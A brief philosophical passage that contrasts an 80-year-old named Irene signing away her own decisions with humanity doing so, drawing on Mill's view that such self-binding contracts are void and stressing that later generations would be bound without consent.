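The biggest difference between Irene signing away her decisions and humanity doing so is that humanity would also bind people not yet born. Irene, at 80, would bind only herself, and Mill still thought such a contract should be void. Later generations would inherit the arrangement without ever having run their own affairs. Unlike Irene, who can remember having her own key, they would have no other life to compare theirs with.
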